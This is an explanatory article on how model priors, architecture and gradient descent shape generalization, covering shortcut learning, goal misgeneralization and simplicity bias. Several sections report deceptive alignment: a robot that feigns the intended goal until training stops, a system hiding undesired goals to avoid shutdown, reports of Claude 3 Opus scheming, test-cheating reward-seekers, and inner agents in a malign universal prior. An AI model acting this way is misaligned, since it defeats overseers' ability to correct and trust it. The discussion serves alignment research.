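# Designing model priors and model spaces so that machine learning generalizes as intended

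## Why do training data not settle how a model will generalize?

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make software that tells cats from dogs, a programmer collects labelled pictures and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose model until its answers match the labels. Today that model is usually a neural network, which has between thousands and many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. People then use the model on pictures nobody has labelled. How it behaves on such new inputs is its generalization. Intended generalization means that it behaves on them as its designers meant, which requires more than a good match to the training examples.

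Examples alone cannot ensure that a model generalizes as intended, because many different models fit any finite set of them. The outcome also depends on which models the training procedure can produce and which of those that fit the examples it favors. Research on model spaces and model priors tries to shape both deliberately, drawing on statistics and the mathematical theory of induction. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that a capable system could behave as intended in training but not afterwards.

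### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. On pictures where shape and corner were unrelated, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to rely on the objects' positions and had learned nothing useful about their shapes.

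This toy case is enough to fix the vocabulary. The *model space* is the set of models that training could in principle return. Here that means every setting of the network's parameters, which takes in the corner rule, the shape rule, a rule that counts white pixels (the moons are smaller) and an enormous number of rules that get many pictures wrong. The *prior* is the weight each model has before the data come in, whether someone states it openly or the training method implies it. *Search* is whatever process picks a model out of the space. For neural networks it is usually gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that should reduce the error. The *search criterion* is the score by which the search ranks models. In this case it is the error on the examples, though size, speed or a judgement of a model's workings could also enter into it. *Inductive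 bias* covers everything other than the data that makes training return one fitting model and not another. (Some authors, Geirhos and colleagues among them, use the term more widely and count the training data too.)

Humans sort such pictures by shape and expect a machine to do the same, but no training picture contains that expectation, so some bias has to determine how the machine generalizes. The "no free lunch" theorems give the extreme case. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen cases right on a two-way classification. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) replies that almost all of those labellings are patternless, while real data have a great deal of structure, so a bias towards simple rules works well across many fields. That seems right, but it does not help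 much with the stars, where the corner rule may well be the simpler one for a network of that design.

Chance also affects how a model generalizes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in a training run. The comparisons covered computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The models scored alike on held-out examples from the training domain but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters in use. A mistake that every model learned from the data would not explain these differences.

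### Equal fit leaves the prior in charge

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much work the prior does. For two models A and B and training data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds between the two models after seeing the data. The first factor on the right compares how well the models predicted the data, and the second is the prior odds. When both models predicted the data equally well, the first factor is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A million more pictures with the stars in their usual corners would not change the odds.

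One common prior weights models by their description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down in a fixed language. A model of K bits gets a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the corner rule takes 90 bits and the shape rule takes 100. The prior then favours the corner rule by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and so does the posterior.

A little of the right evidence overturns even odds like these. Suppose each rule allows for some noise and gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.99. One picture of a star in a moon's corner then multiplies the odds by 99 in favour of shape. Two such pictures multiply them by 9,801, which more than cancels the ten-bit advantage of 1,024 to 1. The prior decides between the rules only when the training data contain no such pictures.

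Ordinary training does not compute Bayes' rule. Gradient descent returns one model, and nobody writes down its prior, although experiments can measure some of it. For example, Goldblum and colleagues found a bias towards simple number sequences even in untrained language models. But as with Bayes' rule, when the data do not distinguish between two models, something other than the data determines which one is favored.

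### What a learning guarantee covers

Learning theory has a guarantee for models with short descriptions, the Occam bound. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a general version of it to argue that the success of very large networks needs no new theory. Take n training examples, drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the space satisfies, for its own length of K bits,

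true error ≤ training error + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

where the true error is the share of mistakes the model would make on an endless supply of new examples from that same source.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the probability that the true error of a model fixed in advance exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Each model gets a share of the permitted failure probability in proportion to its prior, δ × 2^−K. Setting the Hoeffding bound equal to that share and solving for t gives the square root above. The shares add up to at most δ if the weights 2^−K add up to at most 1, which holds when no model's code is the beginning of another's. If the space has M models of equal weight, K ln 2 becomes ln M, and the result is the older bound for finite model spaces, a corollary in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*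 (2025).

For a 1,000-bit model, 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 693 and ln 20 is about 3. Their sum divided by 200,000 is 0.00348, and the square root of that is about 0.059. So with 95% confidence, a model of this size that makes no mistakes in training will be wrong on at most 5.9% of new examples. The bound depends on how far the trained model compresses rather than its number of parameters, so versions of it can give informative results for networks with billions of parameters, as Wilson notes.

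The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. The corner rule satisfies it because the rule makes no errors on pictures that keep the old arrangement. When the corners are swapped, the rule is wrong every time, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the swapped pictures are *out of distribution*, meaning they come from a different range of situations than the training data. More elaborate theorems of the same family have the same limit. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that a standard guarantee relates performance on sampled examples to expected performance under the same distribution and the same measure of error. In its example, a cow detector that was trained and passed its tests on grassy fields may miss a cow standing on sand.

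The name "Occam" can also mislead, because the theorem gives guarantees for short models but does not show that the shorter of two fitting models is the right one. Lengthening the 1,000-bit model by ten bits moves the bound only from 0.0590 to 0.0593, even though the prior favors the shorter model by 1,024 to 1. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar criticism of a famous earlier paper titled "Occam's Razor", whose theorems are sound but give no reason to choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well.

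### Shortcuts, wrong goals and malign solutions

A *shortcut* is a rule, such as the corner rule, that fits the training data through a feature the designers did not mean the model to use. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that did well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

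*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) supplied what has become the standard example for models that act in an environment rather than label pictures. The researchers trained a model (the agent) to play a simple video game, CoinRun, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent to earn more reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran the course capably, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

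"Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, just as shape and corner had given the same labels. To test a third candidate, "go to the wall", the team made the wall passable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different proxies for the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent generalize much better, which is consistent with the calculation for the two misplaced stars.

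Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at dodging monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the internal state of such an agent and concluded that it does not seem to represent the coin at all.

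That last finding is a reason to be careful with the word "goal". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, regardless of what the model represents internally. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the abilities the intended task needs, but its behaviour in a new setting fits some other task instead. Shah and colleagues count a model as having an ability if a little further tuning would bring it out, so an agent with no internal representation of the coin may be a borderline case. A clearer case is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating sums with two unknowns, in which the computer first requests the missing values. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still produced the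 question "What's 6?" before answering.

A wrong goal such as "go right" overlaps with a shortcut, since both rely on an unintended feature, but an agent with a wrong goal stays competent when the setting changes. It can therefore skilfully reach a bad outcome, whereas an agent that breaks down does little. The goals that agents pursue in new settings can also be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects in combinations absent from training. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour, and goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second. However, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained on yellow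 lines favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, even though both groups used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The preferences are orderly within a set-up, but it would be rash to assume that they carry over to another.

A *malign solution* does well in training because doing well serves some other aim, which it may act on later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the idea as "deceptive alignment" and illustrated it with a robot on a small grid. The designers want the robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training changes its parameters only after the first two runs. If the robot heads for B at once, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training leaves it alone, and it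 reaches B in the other three. This strategy makes sense only if the model's aim extends past the next parameter update, the model knows roughly what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

Shah and colleagues compare a system that does its task as intended with one that has an undesired goal and knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Both behave identically in training, even if the scoring is flawless. As long as the second system can recognize when it is in training, no added training data would distinguish the two, including the kind that fixed the CoinRun agent, so the odds between them stay at the prior odds.

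How much prior weight such models have is disputed, and a sufficiently broad prior may include programs that contain scheming agents. There is now some direct evidence of scheming, though not much. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites Claude 3 Opus, an older language model from Anthropic, as scheming in certain contexts for values related to animal welfare or harmlessness, though rarely overall. The essay also describes two other types of model that training can reward as highly as schemers: models that seek reward or selection for its own sake, and bundles of narrow habits that happen to score well. It adds that if cheating on a test earns more reward than honest work, the intended model fits the training data less well than models that cheat, so the data count against it. A companion piece, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,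 explains why motive matters even when behavior is the same. A model that cheats on tests out of trained habit is unlikely to go on to novel strategies, while a competent reward-seeker has reason to look for them.

### What a designer can change

The usual remedy is more varied data, which works well when someone can foresee the relevant variety. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee all of it, because countless features of the world stay the same throughout any training set. Besides varying the data, a designer can change which models are in the model space, how much weight each has, or the criterion that ranks them.

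The first of these would have worked for the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own connections. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, would not have taken the corner shortcut. But a designer who misjudges the problem may exclude the right answer along with the wrong ones.

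For that reason, Wilson argues for keeping the model space large and adding a soft preference that gives some models more weight than others, instead of imposing hard limits. In one of his demonstrations, a flexible curve with a penalty that rises with the complexity of each term did at least as well as both a rigid curve and an unpenalized flexible one, on every problem and at every sample size he tried. A soft preference works well when data can correct it, but it is a weaker protection against a malign solution that matches all the data, because that solution keeps some weight that no example can remove.

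Two models with the same outputs on the training data tie under any criterion that depends only on those outputs. A criterion that also depended on how each model reaches its answers could break the tie. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to select models that give good outputs for good reasons. This requires a *transparent model*, one whose workings people or tools can read accurately enough to judge. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* warned in 2019 that such a search may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

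## What do neural networks favour by default?

A neural network's unwritten prior exists because many settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours come from far more settings than others. The *parameter-to-function map* takes each setting of the parameters to the function that the network then computes, where a function is simply the full list of answers, one for each possible input. If someone fills in the parameters at random, the chance of getting a particular function f is

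P(f) = the share of parameter space, weighted by how the parameters are drawn, that maps to f

A network with two parameters shows the effect. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" when wx + b is above zero. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, copy the input, and reverse the input. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero, the point (w, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The settings for "always yes" and "always no" each fill a wedge of 135 degrees, while those for "copy" and "reverse" each fill 45 degrees. The prior over the four functions is therefore 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, even though nobody set it explicitly. If the only training example is that 0 should give "no", both "always no" and "copy" fit it, but randomly sampled parameters that fit the example would give "always no" three times as often as "copy".

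### Measuring the prior

Nobody can draw the wedges for networks of a useful size, but we can sample parameters at random. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* did this 100 million times for a fully connected network of ten layers with seven-bit inputs, and recorded which functions came out. There are 128 such inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) ways of answering yes or no to all of them. The paper measured the complexity K of a function by how short a standard compression method could make its list of 128 answers. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, much like the description-length prior.

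That rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so almost all functions are complex. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the functions fitting its data would nearly always pick a complex one, and in this experiment such a learner did no better than chance on new inputs. A prior of 2^−K cancels this growth, making simple functions as a group about as likely as complex ones, so the training data can determine which group the learner favours.

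Earlier studies had also found a bias towards simplicity, but they could hardly vary it, so some other property of networks might have explained the good generalization. The 2025 experiment varied the bias by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function (the fixed curve that each unit in a network applies to its input). With tanh, drawing the starting parameters from a wider range weakens the bias. The team trained networks with a narrow and a wide range on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, using 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Even the weakened prior gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was too little to offset the 2^K growth.

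The team could also predict what training would produce by multiplying the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit all the training examples. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks. Results were similar for handwritten digits and small photographs, where wider starting ranges and more layers hurt generalization, although those systems are too big for the full calculation.

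### Architecture sets the bias

A network's bias toward simple functions depends partly on its activation function, which each unit applies to its input. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this bias by filling networks with random weights, computing their outputs over a regular grid of inputs, and measuring the complexity of the resulting pattern, for instance by how much rapid oscillation it contained. Virtually all networks with ReLU activations, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, produced simple patterns, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights larger.

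Other parts of a network also affect its bias towards simplicity. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed strongly towards simplicity. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers do, pushed towards complexity. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, combine all three. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, showed the bias towards simple sequences that Goldblum and colleagues had found. Changing its activation function made that bias stronger or weaker.

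The preference for simple functions therefore comes from design choices and is not shared by all neural networks. The same team built a network with no preference for slow oscillations over fast ones. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless. A ReLU network can also represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

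Whether the usual bias helps depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function. An inner loop trained a new network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and gained very little. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, the learned functions closed the gap by allowing sharper jumps. On addition modulo 27, training converged about ten times faster. The standard components suit images well, probably because researchers spent years tuning them on images.

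### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

These measurements of random networks explain trained ones only if gradient descent tends to find the functions that occupy the most parameter space. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this on a large scale. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and computes each step from a small batch of examples.

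The main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and repeated this a million times from different random starts. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network made no errors on them. Two runs counted as the same function if their networks gave the same labels to all 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30.

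For comparison, they needed the distribution that results from drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training data, which is a Bayesian posterior with P(f) as its prior. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

The two methods found 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under the Bayesian posterior. A function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The two probabilities were also clearly correlated for other networks and data, including film reviews, though often less tightly. The remaining differences, which the paper calls "second order",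 varied with settings such as the batch size.

This agreement is impressive but narrow, because it covers only 100 test images from the same source as the training images. Two networks that label those images identically count as one function, even if they would label unfamiliar pictures differently. So we can't tell from the experiment whether gradient descent and random sampling would produce the same rule for the stars and moons.

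Another way to test the idea is to guess parameters until a network happens to fit. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2022 and reported that guessed networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Their *volume hypothesis* is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that generalize badly. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) re-examined the comparison and found that poorly chosen starting parameters had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. With a better choice, the trained networks generalized significantly better than the guessed ones. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones further but had little effect on the guessed ones. Guessing is so slow that these tests used only two classes and at most 32 training examples.

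Another group had found support for the volume hypothesis using much larger training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. To estimate how many networks have each pair of training and test accuracies, they used a method from statistical physics in which a random walk through the space of networks changes a few weights at a time. Each time the walk reaches a pair, the method makes that pair a little harder to reach again. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the size of these corrections gives the estimate. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, nearly all limited to two values. Over training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew.

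Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied matrix factorization, a common simplified model of a neural network. It proved that the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep relative to its width but fails when the network is wide relative to its depth, in which case gradient descent is necessary for good generalization.

The match between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior is thus an unproven hypothesis with decent support, as Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning*, which relies on it. Most of the support comes from small classifiers. Even *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which argues that the prior is important, suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

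### Why more parameters can help

Wilson's case for a large model space with soft preferences also relies on volume. Neural networks can fit anything, including images with random labels, which they can learn perfectly. Yet the same networks generalize well when the labels are correct, despite the warning in older textbooks that a model able to fit anything will generalize badly. Wilson gets the same behaviour from his penalized flexible curve, this time a polynomial of order 150. It passes through every point when the data are pure noise, but gives a sensible curve when the data have structure.

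Wilson argues that a neural network's size is partly responsible for its preference for simple solutions. Adding parameters creates more directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss much. Solutions that tolerate such movement, called flat solutions, then take up a growing share of the parameter space. Their parameters can also be stored with less precision, so they compress well, which tightens the Occam bound. For a network with millions of parameters, one version of the bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on a standard set of small photographs.

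The same reasoning explains "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. The second fall starts around the size at which the network can fit the training data perfectly. From that size on, many solutions have the same training loss, and the flat ones become easier to find as their volume grows.

The bound proves Wilson's claim that a huge model space need not prevent generalization. Wilson's further claim, that networks do not need the biases of stochastic gradient descent, is less well supported. It rests partly on the guessing experiment by Chiang and colleagues, which the 2024 follow-up undercut, though Wilson also cites work in which gradient descent without random batches did nearly as well. The effect of width is unclear too. Wilson cites evidence that the data determine fewer directions in larger networks once they are trained, while Teney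 and colleagues found in 2024 that width did not affect the complexity of random networks. These findings are compatible because one concerns trained networks and the other untrained ones, but together they suggest that some of the benefit of width arises during training.

### The local learning coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of neural network complexity that gives "flat" an exact meaning. For a solution w*, V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^−λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the loss at w*.

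Suppose there are two parameters and the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², w₂ has no effect and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε now divides the area by √2, so λ = 1/2. A parameter that the data constrain in the ordinary quadratic way adds 1/2 to λ, and a free parameter adds nothing. In neural networks, so many parameter changes have little or no effect on the loss that λ can be far below half the number of parameters.

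The coefficient determines how a Bayesian learner would divide its belief between two solutions. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is worse by ε has lost a factor of e^(−nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the best still carry much weight. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, or n^−λ. For solutions A and B this gives

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ (L_B − L_A) × n + (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

Here P(A) and P(B) are the posterior probabilities of the regions around the two solutions, L is the average loss per training example, and the logarithms are natural. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n.

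If the two solutions have equal loss and B's coefficient is higher by 5, then with a million examples, log n is about 13.8 and the log odds are 5 × 13.8, or about 69 nats, in favour of A. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) This corresponds to odds of about 10^30 to 1. Yet B would be equally probable if its loss were lower by only 0.00007 nats per example, because the loss term grows with n and the coefficient term only with log n.

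The second term grows with the number of examples because the formula compares two regions of parameter space, and each new example removes weight from settings that fit slightly less well. The region with the higher coefficient loses weight faster. The corner rule and the shape rule were two fixed rules, so a million more pictures of stars in their usual corners would not change the odds between them.

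Researchers estimate λ by running gradient descent with added noise around a solution and measuring how far the loss rises on average. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a related measure of local volume that needs only a few samples. The odds formula describes a Bayesian posterior, so it applies to trained networks only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like sampling from that posterior. Wang and Murfet add some evidence that it does, from networks that learn to classify strings of brackets.

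### Simple does not mean intended

A function's share of parameter space has no built-in connection to what the designers wanted. Pakman and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing the volume hypothesis, that whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the test as well as on the training set and the network, whereas a bias towards simplicity is a property of the learning set-up. Large volume does not reliably indicate good performance even on ordinary test data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that with small datasets, the largest-volume solutions do not generalize best, and that adding data changes which solutions have large volume.

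The best-known demonstration of the problem is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). The researchers built datasets in which several features of differing simplicity each predicted the label perfectly. In one dataset, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. They randomized individual features to see which ones the trained networks used. Across several architectures, optimizers and activation functions, the networks relied only on the simplest feature. Such a network can't use the other features when the simplest one stops predicting the label. The study used artificial data partly because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later supplied a definition for networks with a single hidden layer and established that they have the bias.

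Designers can shift this preference, within limits. In 2025, Teney and colleagues tested the combined images again and found that an ordinary ReLU network used only the digits. Its accuracy was at chance when only the photographs were informative. With a learned activation function, the same network relied much more on the photographs. But to learn that function, the team needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and adding a few such images to the training set would have counted against the digit rule directly. The effect also faded with long enough training, and the networks ended up relying mainly on the simple feature.

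Biasing networks towards complexity isn't a general remedy either. In a related test from 2024, Teney and colleagues trained networks on digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity used the colour. As the researchers weakened the bias, accuracy on the digits rose to a peak and then fell again. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* nevertheless recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. It uses a deliberately small network to test for shortcuts. If that network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains one.

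The amount of data also affects which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models training as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total length is the length of the rule itself plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on each example. Suppose the intended rule is 1,000 bits longer than a shortcut but needs 0.1 fewer bits of correction per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 10,000 examples, after which the intended rule does. If the shortcut fits the training data just as well as the intended rule, it gives the shorter description however many examples there are.

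More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. An even longer rule may predict the training labels slightly better by using unreliable details of the setting, and with enough examples it gives the shortest combined description of rule and labels. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that carried both a misleading colour and a set of small watermarks, which a network could exploit only by memorizing many patterns. As the training set grew, the features that networks relied on changed in the order expected from the description lengths. Networks may therefore favour the intended rule only within a certain range of dataset sizes, relying on colour when there is less data and on the watermarks when there is more.

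## Why might a very broad prior favour a malign solution?

A designer who fears that a network's built-in preferences will give the intended rule too little weight could start from a *universal prior*, an idea from the 1960s that gives some weight to every predictor a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff's version uses the description-length weights, 2^−K for a program of K bits, and the probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the digit after 0101, one compares the totals for 01010 and 01011. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the same idea in terms of sampling, where a string is probable if randomly drawn programs tend to produce it.

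In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents with their own aims could control much of what this prior predicts. The argument is strange, and nobody has proved it formally. Christiano thinks a related problem affects neural networks, whose model spaces are also very broad.

### What the guarantee leaves open

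A prior P is universal if, for every computable rival Q, there is a constant c above zero such that every string x satisfies

P(x) > c × Q(x)

Solomonoff's prior meets this condition because it is a weighted mixture that already includes Q. If Q takes K bits to write down, c is roughly 2^−K. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a limit on prediction error. If the error on each prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, then P's total error exceeds Q's by at most about K bits, however long the string is. With K = 1,000 and a million predictions, the excess averages at most about 0.001 bits per prediction.

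The limit restricts the total loss but not its timing. Giving a probability of one in a million to something that then happens adds about 20 bits of loss, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows 50 such mistakes, and they could all fall on the predictions that matter most. For the first thousand yes-or-no predictions, the limit guarantees nothing better than chance, because giving each answer a probability of one half would also lose only 1,000 bits.

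The constant also depends on the programming language. Priors built on different languages converge as data accumulate, but they can differ greatly before then. No machine can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that computable approximations do not always converge. Anyone using one may therefore have no guarantee that the choice of language eventually stops mattering.

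### Direct and indirect hypotheses

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that a broad prior contains other priors. A belief about the world can enter the broad prior directly, as a program that computes the right predictions, or indirectly, through a program that weighs hypotheses in its own way and arrives at the right one.

Christiano's example is a language in which programmers must repeat every character ten times. The language can express any program, so its prior is still universal. A program that takes L characters in an ordinary language takes 10L in this one. A programmer could instead write an interpreter for the ordinary language and feed it the original program without the repetition. If the interpreter takes I characters in the ordinary language, the total length is 10I + L. With L = 1,000 and I = 200, the direct version takes 10,000 characters and the interpreted version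 takes 3,000. The interpreted version is shorter for any program above about 222 characters, and because weight falls exponentially with length, that version gets nearly all the weight.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, builds a similar language out of Python, which has an "exec" command that runs quoted text as code. Even a program that prints "Hello, world!" is shorter when it uses "exec", at 66 characters instead of 67. Xu adds that any safety features the new language had and Python lacked would be of little use, because nearly all the shortest programs would use "exec" and so bypass them. Similarly, a designer might choose an outer prior carefully and find that an inner one determines how the system generalizes.

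An interpreter is harmless, but a program could also contain an agent that thinks. Picking programs at random is a poor way to form beliefs, even in a good language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could improve on it, for instance by setting aside hypotheses on which it would not exist or on which nothing it did would matter. Suppose a program containing such an agent takes A bits, and the agent gives the data a probability of q. That program contributes 2^−A × q to the prior's total, while a direct program of D bits contributes 2^−D. The indirect program counts for more whenever

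A + log₂(1/q) < D

Christiano expects this to hold for realistic data and the usual universal priors. Most of the later dispute is about whether it does and what the agent would want.

Christiano sees two dangers if it does hold. The first concerns questions whose answers nobody can check, which he discusses in another essay, *Inaccessible Information*. A model trained to answer questions in everyday language might work through an inner agent that reasons about how people use words. Training rewards that agent for answers people can check, but its idea of a good answer may not carry over to questions whose answers they can't. Systems with simple aims might never need those answers, so this would mainly handicap systems meant to serve people's wider interests.

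The second danger is a malign solution like the robot on the grid. Many aims would give an agent a reason to predict well while someone is checking, so the simplest good predictor may have an aim unrelated to prediction. Christiano regards both dangers as major obstacles in theory but is unsure how serious they are in practice. He would like to give the outer system a prior so good that no inner agent can improve on it, perhaps by learning that prior from human judgement.

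### Universes inside programs

Xu sets out the version of the argument that most critics discuss. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning, with instructions for finding the keyboard. The third may well be shorter than the first two, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, and the prior doesn't penalize long running times. A fourth program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and print whatever they decide to output.

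The inhabitants might have a motive to influence the prior's predictions. If their physics is simple, they can work out that their universe carries weight in the prior. They can then look for places that a short program would be likely to read, such as one cell of a grid sampled at regular intervals, and take control of them. They write accurate predictions there of the data that users of the prior have seen, which keeps their program's weight high. When a prediction is about to settle a decision they care about, they write whatever serves their aims.

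To estimate how many bytes it takes to specify such a universe, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In a favourable language, the rules take about 4 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern leading to intelligent life would take about 8 more, and the instructions for reading the output about 2. Allowing for error, he puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes, far less than the million or so bytes of observations he expects to accompany an important decision. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, since nobody knows how small a pattern could lead to intelligence.

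The inhabitants can concentrate on predicting well in universes where people use a version of the prior that favours them, and on important decisions. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes qualify, and perhaps one in a thousand decisions. Concentrating on these cases would multiply the inhabitants' weight in them by between 10^9 and 10^12, which is equivalent to shortening their description by 30 to 40 bits. But even a universe that can be described in 10 bytes takes 80 bits to specify, so this gain would not be enough. For the scheme to work, the inhabitants would also need a shorter way to specify whose observations they are predicting.

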